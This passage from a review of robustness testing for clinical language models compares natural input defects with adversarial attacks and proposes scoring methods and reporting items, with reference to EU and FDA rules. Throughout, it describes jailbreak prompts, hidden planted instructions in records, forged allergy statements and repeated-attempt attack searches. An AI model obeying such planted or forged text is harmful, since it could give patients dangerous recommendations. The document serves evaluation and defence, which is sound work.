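Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions much more stable under common perturbations. Testing the defence only against attacks would not have shown this benefit.

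The best argument for a link is geometric. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, in which the classifier's errors fill some region. Random noise moves the image a long way in a random direction, while an attack moves it a short way towards the nearest error. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the distance to that error:

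d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, noise of this strength moves the image a distance of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy image is. Neural networks are not linear, but the ones Ford and colleagues tested roughly followed the formula. On this view, any classifier that sometimes fails in noise will have adversarial examples nearby.

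Their training results only partly supported the link. Training on attacked images improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the model trained on attacked images was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model.

Text does not have this geometry. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, and a copying error produces a fluent but false sentence, unlike random noise. Even the effect of typing errors varies between models. According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), language models respond similarly to word-level noise, but their response to character-level noise depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model.

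A simpler version of the argument holds for text. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the plausible ways to write "No penicillin allergy." Someone who tries 200 of them, chosen independently, has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. If the model fails on 0.01% of wordings, the chance is only 2%. A low error rate on ordinary inputs therefore gives some protection against a persistent patient, though less against a program that learns from each failed attempt. However, one successful attack is not enough to infer the error rate, because it is possible at either rate.

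### What happened on real photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models to see whether resistance to artificial changes predicts performance on new, unaltered photographs. Models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on new photographs too, so the researchers measured "effective robustness", the accuracy on new photographs beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

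Effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new collection of photographs, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness under artificial corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness under attacks. As a partial exception, models trained against attacks gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but ordinary models were still more accurate overall on one of the two video sets.

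Something similar may be true of language. Taori and colleagues cite work by Belinkov and Bisk that found limited transfer between artificial and natural word errors. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) is more encouraging. Training on artificial typing errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the translation quality lost to real spelling mistakes, but it made no significant difference on a second test set.

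The image result also may not apply to current language models. In the image study, only larger and more varied training data improved robustness to several natural changes, and developers train language models on an enormous variety of text. That could explain why typing errors and lay wording now do fairly little harm. It gives less reason to expect models to resist a forged specialist opinion, which looks like the reliable text in their training data.

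The evidence is mixed on whether the two kinds of test would agree better if testers used only realistic attacks. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that this restriction removed 90% of adversarial errors on an artificial image task, and that the remaining errors resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images. In the medical work by Hong and colleagues described earlier, however, the selected distracting sentences were no stranger than the unselected ones but did far more harm.

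### General language models given both tests

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared two diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes, with two conventional models of similar size. They introduced natural noise, such as typing errors and missing words, in 32 ways, and separately searched for short strings that, when added to a question, would make each model fail.

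The search reduced accuracy by 44 points for LLaMA-3-8B and 25 points for Qwen2.5-7B, both conventional models, but by no more than 5 points for either diffusion model. On natural noise, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost proportionally less accuracy than LLaMA-3 in about nine out of ten conditions, while the other diffusion model, Dream-7B, lost proportionally less than Qwen2.5 in fewer than half. Dream's apparent resistance to attack therefore did not predict how typing errors would affect its accuracy.

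The attack result may be partly an artefact of the models' low starting accuracy. In the main test, LLaDA answered only 18.5% of the unaltered trivia questions correctly, and Dream 22%. If the published drops are in percentage points, as they appear to be, LLaDA could hardly have reached the 20-point drop that counted as a successful attack.

### Medical models given both tests

The labels for these tests can be confusing. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in 15 languages, says that robustness, "unlike adversarial attacks", concerns stability in typical use, but then lists adversarial attacks among its four robustness tests. Those attacks consist of misspellings, mixed languages, irrelevant text and confusing abbreviations, which *CLINIC* describes as simulating real variation. They are closer to misleading clinical inputs than to attacks.

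The real attacks in the benchmark are the jailbreaks in its safety part. These prompts are meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and a program repeatedly rewrites some of them. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each model refused alongside its result on a consistency test. In that test, the tester mentions a risk factor, then says it does not apply, and measures how similar the answer stays. The figures are for the eight languages with the most training text.

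| Model | Consistency (similarity of answers) | Jailbreak prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.765 | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA | 0.753 | 40.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.751 | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.749 | 37.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.746 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.745 | 53.7% |
| UltraMedical | 0.731 | 38.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.724 | 39.6% |
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 0.694 | 45.2% |
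| MMedLLama | 0.657 | 39.9% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 47.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.626 | 48.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.27, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 13 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The weak agreement also depends on the three commercial models, which do well on both tests. Among the other ten, the correlation is −0.35.

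The consistency score measures whether the answer stays similar, not whether it is right. In one of the benchmark's examples, a patient who needs aspirin has no history of ulcers in the first version and several bleeding ulcers in the second. A good model should change its advice, which would lower its score. The benchmark may also have favoured GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and judged the refusals.

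The other tests in CLINIC don't show a strong link either. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA was one of the two best models on misspellings and other noise in every language group, but ranked between ninth and twelfth on jailbreaks. The test of lay wording can't be used to rank the models, because none lost more than one point of accuracy.

Two adversarial tests can also give different results for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 refused the fewest jailbreaks in all three of CLINIC's language groups. In the DAS tests, published as *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, it was one of only two models that did not usually change their answers within three rounds. The DAS tests measured whether models could be pushed into changing exam answers, while the jailbreaks requested unsafe advice, and a model can do well on the first task without doing well on the second.

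*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) does not directly compare the two kinds of test, although its description suggests that it does. It separates natural robustness from adversarial weakness and warns that targeted prompts can produce harmful outputs, but its main results cover only rewording meant to preserve the meaning. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when words changed and to 94.2% when sentence structure changed. The paper reports no matching score for attacks.

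The study's models are also old. Two of them, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, were not built to write free text, so their scores of at least 90% for following instructions are hard to interpret. Some word replacements may also have changed the meaning, since one suggested synonym for "auscultation" (listening to the body) is "stethoscope".

### When both tests look for the same failure

Results agree more closely in CPB-Bench, the benchmark of consultations with difficult but sincere patients. For the nine models in the earlier table, the rank correlation between failures on the original contradictions and failures on the constructed ones is 0.64, although the original counts are so small that one or two cases could change the order. Still, some of the disagreement in CLINIC probably comes from its tests measuring different failures, rather than from one input being natural and the other adversarial.

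*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a weak counterexample to the idea that a result on one kind of test predicts the other. In the paper's first version, three cancer specialists rated answers to 25 questions from a patient support website. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.91. The order reversed on the adversarial questions, which contained false assumptions. Gemini fully corrected 27.2% of the assumptions and GPT-4-Turbo 15.4%.

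The specialists rated the whole answer in the first test, while GPT-4o judged only the correction in the second, so the reversal may have occurred because the tests measure different skills. The way the questions were selected may also have caused some of the reversal. Zhu and colleagues searched for questions against three models separately, and 868 of the 1,692 candidates came from the search against GPT-4o. GPT-4o then corrected only 5.8% in the final set. GPT-4-Turbo was not a target, but it may share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

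Taori and colleagues saw a similar effect with photographs that an older classifier had misclassified. Models weaker than that classifier scored close to chance on them. Among stronger models, accuracy on those photographs rose by at least eight points for every point of accuracy on the ordinary test. A test set built from one model's failures can therefore make other models of the same period look weaker than they are and exaggerate the progress of later ones.

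Results on one misleading input may not even predict results on another. In the public health tests by Zhao and Yang, GPT-4.1 Nano lost nothing from lay wording but 8 points from false health claims, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.7 points from lay wording and 2.4 from false claims. The effect of false claims also varied by task, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 19 points on tweets about vaccines but raising it by 2 on exam questions. Each task had only 100 questions, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the 19-point drop probably isn't.

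### Does protection carry over?

A hospital may care less about rankings than about whether a defence against attacks also helps with honest mistakes. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested general-purpose language models, applying methods designed to defend against attacks to unfamiliar kinds of input, and vice versa. The benefits transferred only to a limited extent. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was close to zero for a small Llama 2 model, negative for a larger one and positive for Mixtral.

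A defence can also do harm, as in CPB-Bench, where the prompts that helped models catch patients' errors also led to more unnecessary corrections. CLINIC suggests that this trade-off can be avoided, at least for refusals. GPT-4o-mini refused 68% of jailbreaks in the table above but only 0.1% of safe questions that contained alarming words. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about as many jailbreaks and 0.4% of the safe questions, but it refused 9% of the safe questions in the middle group of languages.

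A defended model may also reject information that is true but unusual, which is harder to notice than refusing a safe question. For example, if a specialist has tested a patient and removed an old penicillin allergy from the record, a model trained to reject such changes might keep the patient on a worse antibiotic. No published study seems to have measured how often defences cause this in clinical models. CLINIC has a test with unfamiliar drugs approved in 2025, but it gives credit for declining to answer, so a model that rejected everything new would score well.

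### An experiment that would settle it

The missing study would test the same models on the same cases and false statements, once as they occur in practice and once after an adversarial search has altered them. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used part of this design on six small general models. They compared each text replacement found by their search with a random replacement in the same position. The replacements found by the search disrupted all six models more, and because the positions were identical, the number of changes could not explain the difference. But the text came from Wikipedia, and neither kind of replacement resembled a clinical error.

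A clinical version could work as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of false statements from audited records, such as wrong allergy entries, and test each one in its original case. The case must contain enough other information for a good model to notice the conflict.
2. For each model, a program rewords the same false statement 200 times, and clinicians remove any version they would not expect to see in a record. The researchers keep the version that does the most harm, and another chosen at random.
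3. They run both versions again before scoring them, because the worst one may have won through an unlucky run.
4. They add true but unusual statements, such as a genuine note that testing has ruled out an allergy, and count how often each model wrongly rejects them.

Comparing the random version with the original would show the effect of machine rewording, and comparing it with the worst version would show the effect of selection. The researchers could then check whether the models rank in the same order on the original and worst versions, after adjusting for accuracy on unaltered cases. They would need more models than CLINIC had. Even with 30 models, if the observed correlation were 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

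The same materials could be used to test a defence. Researchers would develop it on the selected versions, then measure whether it reduced failures on the original errors and whether it made models reject more of the true statements. If both kinds of test ranked models in nearly the same order, hospitals could compare models more cheaply by using real errors alone, but they would still need a search to find out how many attempts an attacker needs.

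## How should the two kinds of test be designed and scored?

A test with misleading inputs should estimate how much harm a model does in ordinary use, so it needs inputs sampled from practice. Adversarial testing should show how much harm someone could make the model do, which requires searching for inputs that cause it. Chang and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test but don't say how to score them.

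### An average and a maximum

Let z be an input and L(z) the expected harm from the model's response to it. Responses vary, so L(z) is an average over repeated runs. In the simplest version, L(z) is the probability that the model fails, but testers can also weight a dangerous prescription more heavily than a needless question.

For misleading inputs, testers want the expected loss:

R_avg = E_{z∼P}[L(z)] = Σ P(z) L(z)

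P(z) is how often defect z occurs among the defective inputs in ordinary care. Testers multiply the harm from each defect by how common it is, then add up the results.

For adversarial inputs, they want the largest loss:

R_worst = max_{z∈A} L(z)

A is the set of all inputs the attacker could produce. In words, this is the harm from the worst input in that set, however rare it is in practice.

The frequencies P(z) appear only in the average. If a hospital repairs a faulty search menu, fewer records contain the error, so its average loss falls even though the model hasn't changed. The worst loss stays the same as long as somebody can still type the false sentence. A hospital can also lower the worst loss without changing the model by shrinking A, for example by preventing outside clinics' letters from altering the allergy list.

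Testers can estimate the average loss from a random sample. If a model handles 300 randomly chosen defective inputs without failing, its failure rate is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of inputs). No sample can establish the maximum loss. If testers search for failures and find a serious one, they know the maximum is at least that bad, but if they find none, they may have missed one.

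Many attack benchmarks report a mixture of the two, looking for a damaging version of each question and then averaging the results over the questions. This average is useful for comparing models, but it understates what an attacker can do who can also choose the patient.

### Where the inputs come from

The best source of misleading test inputs is a random sample of real messages and records in which auditors have found defects. Such a sample may contain too few examples of rare defects to study, so testers can add more and correct for their overrepresentation afterwards.

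The correction matters. Suppose that 90% of defective allergy records lack a description of the reaction and 10% are out of date, and that a model fails on 1% of the incomplete records and 20% of the outdated ones. Its failure rate in practice is 2.9%. A test with equal numbers of each would report 10.5%. An attacker would simply choose an outdated record every time. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are invented.)

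If nobody has audited the records, testers can still report a failure rate for each type of defect. They should not combine the rates into one figure, because the weights would be guesses.

An adversarial test starts with a threat model, which determines what belongs in A. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in its 2026 cybersecurity guidance that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter, drop or replay the messages on them. A test of a clinical model could be equally specific and assume, for instance, that a person can add one paragraph to a referral letter but cannot see the model's hidden instructions.

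Adversarial inputs need to be clinically plausible only if someone would otherwise notice them. A forged sentence in a note that doctors read has to fit the note, but white text on a white page can contain anything because readers can't see it. Chang and colleagues want testers to separate clinically possible challenges from those that are only technically possible. This helps in estimating routine performance, but a hospital should not ignore an attack just because no honest clinician would write it.

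### Who writes the inputs and who checks them

Many medical benchmarks do not adequately document how their data were checked. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 benchmarks against 46 criteria and found that 31 (55%) had no clear data audit or expert review. A language model gave the initial scores and three researchers revised them. The scoring used only public documents, so some benchmarks may have had unpublished reviews.

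Chang and colleagues distinguish experts who advise on a test, experts who grade its results, and experts who help create it at every stage, from defining the problem to interpreting the results. They expect tests to be most valid when experts help create them in this way. That seems right for misleading inputs, because someone who has never worked on a ward may not know which defects are common there. A separate group should then judge whether the inputs are plausible. If the judges see constructed inputs mixed with genuine ones, without knowing which are which, testers can measure whether the constructed ones stand out.

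An adversarial test needs both clinicians, who can judge whether a reply would hurt a patient, and security specialists, who are more likely to know how to hide text in a scan. The testers should also be independent of the people who built the defence, because builders may unintentionally try only the attacks they prepared for. The FDA recommends that reports of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, state the testers' independence and expertise.

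Both kinds of test lose value once developers have seen the inputs. Chen and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 benchmarks did not address the risk that models had trained on the test questions. They suggest adding unique marker text so that developers can exclude the questions from training, or using only material from after a model's training period. A private sample of hospital records avoids much of the problem. Attacks also go out of date because a developer can block a published list of them without fixing the underlying weakness, so an attack test needs a new search for attacks for each new model or defence.

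### Does the correct answer survive the change?

Clinicians should answer each altered case without seeing the original. Testers can then use those answers to sort the cases into three groups: the correct answer is the same, it has changed, or the text no longer contains enough information to give one. Each group can have its own scoring rule. If the clinicians disagree, testers should report the disagreement as part of the result, and a model should not lose marks for giving the same answer as one of them.

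Checking a few random items may be enough for a sampled test, but it isn't enough after a search, because the search keeps whatever looks like a failure, including mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a program makes 1,000 rewrites, of which 20 accidentally change the correct answer. A good model changes its answer on those 20, and the outdated answer key counts them as failures. If the model truly fails on 2% of the other 980, that adds about 20 more. About half of the recorded failures are then false, even though only 2% of the rewrites are faulty. Clinicians should therefore check every successful attack, or a random sample of them if there are too many.

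### What should the model do?

When an input has an unintentional defect, the right response depends on the defect and on what else the model can read. These are reasonable expectations for common cases.

| Input | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | The chart has no entry about allergies | Ask before recommending a penicillin |
| Contradiction | "No penicillin allergy" beside an entry for anaphylaxis | Flag the conflict and advise against penicillin until someone has checked |
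| Conflict that the record can settle | An old list includes a drug that a later hospital letter stopped | Reconcile the two, and explain which source it used |
| Value too doubtful to use | An adult's weight appears as 7 kg, and the dose depends on weight | Abstain from calculating a dose until someone has weighed the patient |
| Noise | "penecilin alergy" | Answer as it would with correct spelling |
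| Planted instruction | Hidden text tells the model to ignore the allergy list | Disregard it, finish the task, and tell the user about the text |
| Forged fact | An attacker adds "No penicillin allergy" to the note | Respond as to an honest contradiction |
| True but surprising fact | A specialist removed the allergy after testing | Accept it, and cite the test |

A model should respond differently to adversarial inputs than to misleading ones only when the text contains something with no honest purpose, such as a command to the model. Even then, a filter that deletes all commands would be dangerous, because genuine letters contain many instructions to clinicians, such as "stop warfarin before surgery".

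Refusing to answer is also a poor response to an attack, although many tests would count it as a success. Refusing prevents the harmful recommendation, but an attacker who wanted to disable the system would have succeeded. The FDA includes delayed or denied care among the harms that safety assessments should cover.

Asking a question can also delay treatment. In an emergency, a model that lacks information about the patient's allergies should perhaps suggest an antibiotic that is safe either way while someone finds out. To score this properly, testers need a simulated patient or a real person to answer the model's question. A test with a single exchange can give credit for a sensible question, but it can't show whether the model uses the answer. Chang and colleagues propose dialogues with incomplete information as one step towards better evidence, followed by simulated clinical work in which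 no patient is at risk.

### Counting failures and counting attempts

Suppose 8% of consultations contain a contradiction, and a model fails on 1% of those. In 10,000 consultations, 800 contain a contradiction and the model fails in 8 of them.

Now suppose an attacker wants the model to fail and can make 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that no try succeeds is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

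Both results describe the same model, but the 8 failures are spread over everyone who uses it, while the 63% applies to one determined person. To turn the 63% into an expected number of harmed patients, a hospital would need to know how many such people there are, which no test of the model can measure.

The assumption of independence can be wrong in several ways:

- The tries may all concern the same case. If the model always fails on 1% of cases and never on the rest, an attacker who can't change the case succeeds 1% of the time, however many tries there are. If it fails on 2% of tries in half of the cases and never in the other half, the chance is about 43%.
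- Small changes of wording may all meet the same response, so that 100 tries amount to only a few different ones.
- An attacker who learns from each reply can do better than 63%.
- The hospital may notice the attempts and block the account before the hundredth try.

To keep the attacker's chance of success below 5% with 100 independent tries, the failure rate would have to be about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. Demonstrating a rate that low with a random sample would take about 5,800 inputs without a single failure. Limiting the attacker to five tries would keep the chance at 4.9% without improving the model, but it would also inconvenience patients who ask the same question several times because they did not understand the answer.

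These calculations suggest that a test with misleading inputs should report the failure rate for each defect and how common that defect is. An attack test should report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, and the worst harm found.

Reports on both kinds of test should state the denominator used for the attack success rate. If a model first answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and an attack changes 200 of those answers, the rate is 25% of the questions first answered correctly, or 20% of all questions.

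### False alarms

A different model that challenges inputs more readily catches 95% of contradictions but also challenges 10% of sound inputs. If 8% of 10,000 consultations again contain a contradiction, this model would catch 760 of the 800 contradictions and wrongly challenge 920 of the 9,200 sound inputs.

| | Contradiction | Sound input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model challenges it | 760 | 920 | 1,680 |
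| Model does not | 40 | 8,280 | 8,320 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The model makes 760 correct challenges and 920 mistaken ones, so more than half of its challenges are wrong. Clinicians might start to ignore them all, in which case even the correct ones would no longer protect anyone.

A test set made only of defective inputs cannot show this. On the 800 contradictions alone, the model would score 95%, and a model that challenged every statement it read would score 100%.

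The balance also depends on how common contradictions are. In a clinic where they occur in 1% of consultations, the same model would make 95 correct challenges and 990 mistaken ones. Testers should report the two rates separately so that each hospital can apply them to its own records.

Hospitals may have to choose between a suspicious model and one that challenges fewer inputs. If the second model catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly challenges 1% of sound inputs, it makes 640 correct challenges and 92 mistaken ones. The suspicious model catches 120 more contradictions but makes 828 more mistaken challenges, or about seven for each extra contradiction caught. That may be acceptable for severe drug allergies, where a challenge takes a minute and a missed conflict can be fatal, but it would not be for details that have little effect on care.

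The prompts used in CPB-Bench and *Cancer-Myth* to catch patients' false claims produced this kind of trade-off. Attack tests need sound inputs too, including genuine instructions and surprising but true facts.

These counts don't measure what clinicians do with a warning. Chang and colleagues suggest watching clinicians explain their reasoning aloud as they work with a model. This could reveal, for example, that a doctor read a correct warning but misunderstood it. It takes much longer per case, so it suits a small number of carefully written cases.

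### How many repeats?

Chang and colleagues treat the stability of a model's answers under repeated prompting as a separate aspect of reliability and ask researchers to report it. The best number of repeats depends on what the test is meant to estimate.

For an average, new cases are worth more than repeated runs. If testers run n cases k times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

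(B + W/k) / n

where B is how much the chance of failure varies between cases and W is the average variation between runs of the same case. Increasing k reduces only the W part, while increasing n reduces both. For a fixed total number of runs, the most precise design is to run each case once.

A few repeats are still sensible because clinicians have to check every new case, whereas another run costs almost nothing. Repeats also reveal unstable answers. If a model fails on a particular case in one run out of ten, a single run will probably miss the problem, while 30 runs will find it 96% of the time. But testers who run 200 cases five times each should base their margin of error on 200 cases, not 1,000. Ten rewordings of one case also count as one case.

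The threat model for an attack should include the number of tries, since that is part of what the attacker can do. Testers should set the limit before they start and report it with the result. They should also rerun successful inputs to see whether they work again. A one-off success still matters if the attacker needs only one bad answer, as someone seeking a prescription may.

Testers should use the same model settings as in actual use. Reducing random variation makes the results easier to reproduce, but they may then not apply to the system patients encounter.

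### What a result supports

A well-sampled test supports a claim such as "the model failed on 2% of conflicting allergy records from these two hospitals". That estimate may not hold at a hospital with different software or after the developer updates the model. An attack test might show that "someone who could edit one note and make 50 attempts obtained a dangerous recommendation in 30 of 100 cases", which does not mean that 30% of patients are in danger.

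Chang and colleagues conclude that current robustness evidence is insufficient for judging whether to deploy models in clinical decision systems. They attribute this to the tests, not necessarily to the models.

### The division in European law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets slightly different standards for accidental errors and attacks. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors (paragraph 4). Developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans, which for a clinical model could include a separate program that checks every prescription against the allergy list. Systems must also be resilient to attacks by unauthorised third parties, with protection that suits the circumstances and risks (paragraph 5). Paragraph 5 also covers corrupted training data.

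Neither paragraph sets a numerical threshold or a method of measurement, though the Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. Paragraph 3 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but does not expressly require a failure rate for contradictory records or a success rate for attacks. A hospital may therefore need to ask the developer for those figures.

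Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", so it also does not clearly cover a company that is authorised to operate the chatbot and writes hidden instructions to promote its own drug. Other rules may cover this case.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The previous date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

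A developer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Developers of language models often replace the underlying model, so many may lose this exemption quickly, depending on what authorities count as a significant change.

The amended Act could also reduce what Article 15 requires of medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where developers can skip particular requirements because existing product law already gives equal or better protection. Unless it does so for Article 15, that article will apply directly to high-risk medical devices. This is because legislators kept the medical device rules in the part of the Act where its requirements apply in full. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify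 medical devices in Europe, confirms this reading.

### Probability and exploitability in American guidance

The FDA separates safety risk from security risk more sharply than the AI Act does, and recommends a separate assessment of each for every device. Engineers usually judge a safety risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. In its cybersecurity guidance, the FDA states that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident in a "probabilistic manner", meaning from historical data or modelling. It says manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, which is whether someone could make use of a weakness.

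Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable protections, or justify a milder assessment. The FDA expects weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so a weakness that a hired tester can exploit today will probably be easier for criminals to exploit later.

The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions about the same defect. In ordinary software testing, a manufacturer may leave a defect alone because its effect is small or unlikely, but the FDA warns that the same defect may need fixing in security testing because someone could use it to cause greater harm. In the first worked example, a manufacturer might accept 8 failures in 10,000 consultations if the harm was minor. It would find them harder to accept if the sentence that triggered them did so every time and anyone could copy it from a website.

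The two kinds of input also differ in scale. A copying error usually affects one patient, while an altered guideline in a shared library could affect everyone whose doctor consults it. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how a device would withstand attacks that could harm many patients at once. L(z) in the worst-case formula should therefore include the harm to every patient affected.

The FDA also wants manufacturers to make sure a measure against one type of risk does not create the other type. For clinical models, this is a good reason to test a defence on honest records, because a filter that removes suspicious sentences might also remove a true allergy warning.

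The FDA's guidance divides the subject somewhat differently from this terminology. It acknowledges that security failures can be unintentional, and it lists "robustness" among the security tests, under malformed and unexpected inputs. A manufacturer could complete that test with corrupted files without trying a well-formed note that contradicts itself. The recommendations are not binding, although American law requires makers of internet-connected devices to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure.

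If a manufacturer sets probability aside and treats every imaginable attack as equally urgent, it may work on attacks that nobody wants to carry out while copying errors harm patients every week. Exploitability helps to rank attacks by how easy they are, but it gives no common scale for comparing them with honest errors. A hospital with a limited budget still has to make a rough judgement about who would attack it and why.

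American rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. A previous FDA draft on AI-enabled devices lists poisoned data and crafted inputs among the threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and includes 26 questions for the public. The comment period closed on 19 October.

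The paper compares evaluating such a device to training a doctor. The law firm Katten describes a proposed "competency assessment" with benchmark tests outside the clinic, followed by confirmation in clinical use. Expectations would rise with the device's clinical importance and autonomy. DHInsights quotes the FDA as accepting that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". That is a good reason to test only a sample of inputs when estimating ordinary performance, but not when testing security, because an attacker can choose an input that the sample left out.

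### What a test report should state

Chang and colleagues want clinical plausibility and the close involvement of clinical experts added to CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for clinical trials of AI, and DECIDE-AI, the guideline for early clinical evaluation of AI decision support. This would help, but most robustness tests are not clinical studies, so neither guideline would apply to them. Chen and colleagues mention TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline for language models, which may cover more of these tests.

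Whichever guideline includes them, these details would let a reader interpret a robustness result:

1. **Source of the inputs.** Whether the testers sampled them from practice, wrote them or found them by search, and how many they discarded.
2. **Frequency or threat model.** For misleading inputs, how common each defect is and where that figure comes from. For adversarial inputs, the full threat model, including the number of attempts allowed.
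3. **People.** Who wrote and checked the inputs, what their specialties are, and whether they are independent of the developer.
4. **Clinical plausibility.** What share of the inputs clinicians judged plausible, and how often they agreed.
5. **Correct answer.** Whether it stayed the same, changed or became impossible to determine, and who checked.
6. **Expected response.** What counted as a success, including how the testers scored questions and refusals, and how severe the failures were.
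7. **Sound inputs.** How often the model made unnecessary corrections or rejected true information.
8. **Counts.** The denominator of every rate, the number of separate cases, the runs per case and the margin of error.
9. **System.** The model's version and settings, the test date, and any hidden instructions, search tools or defences.
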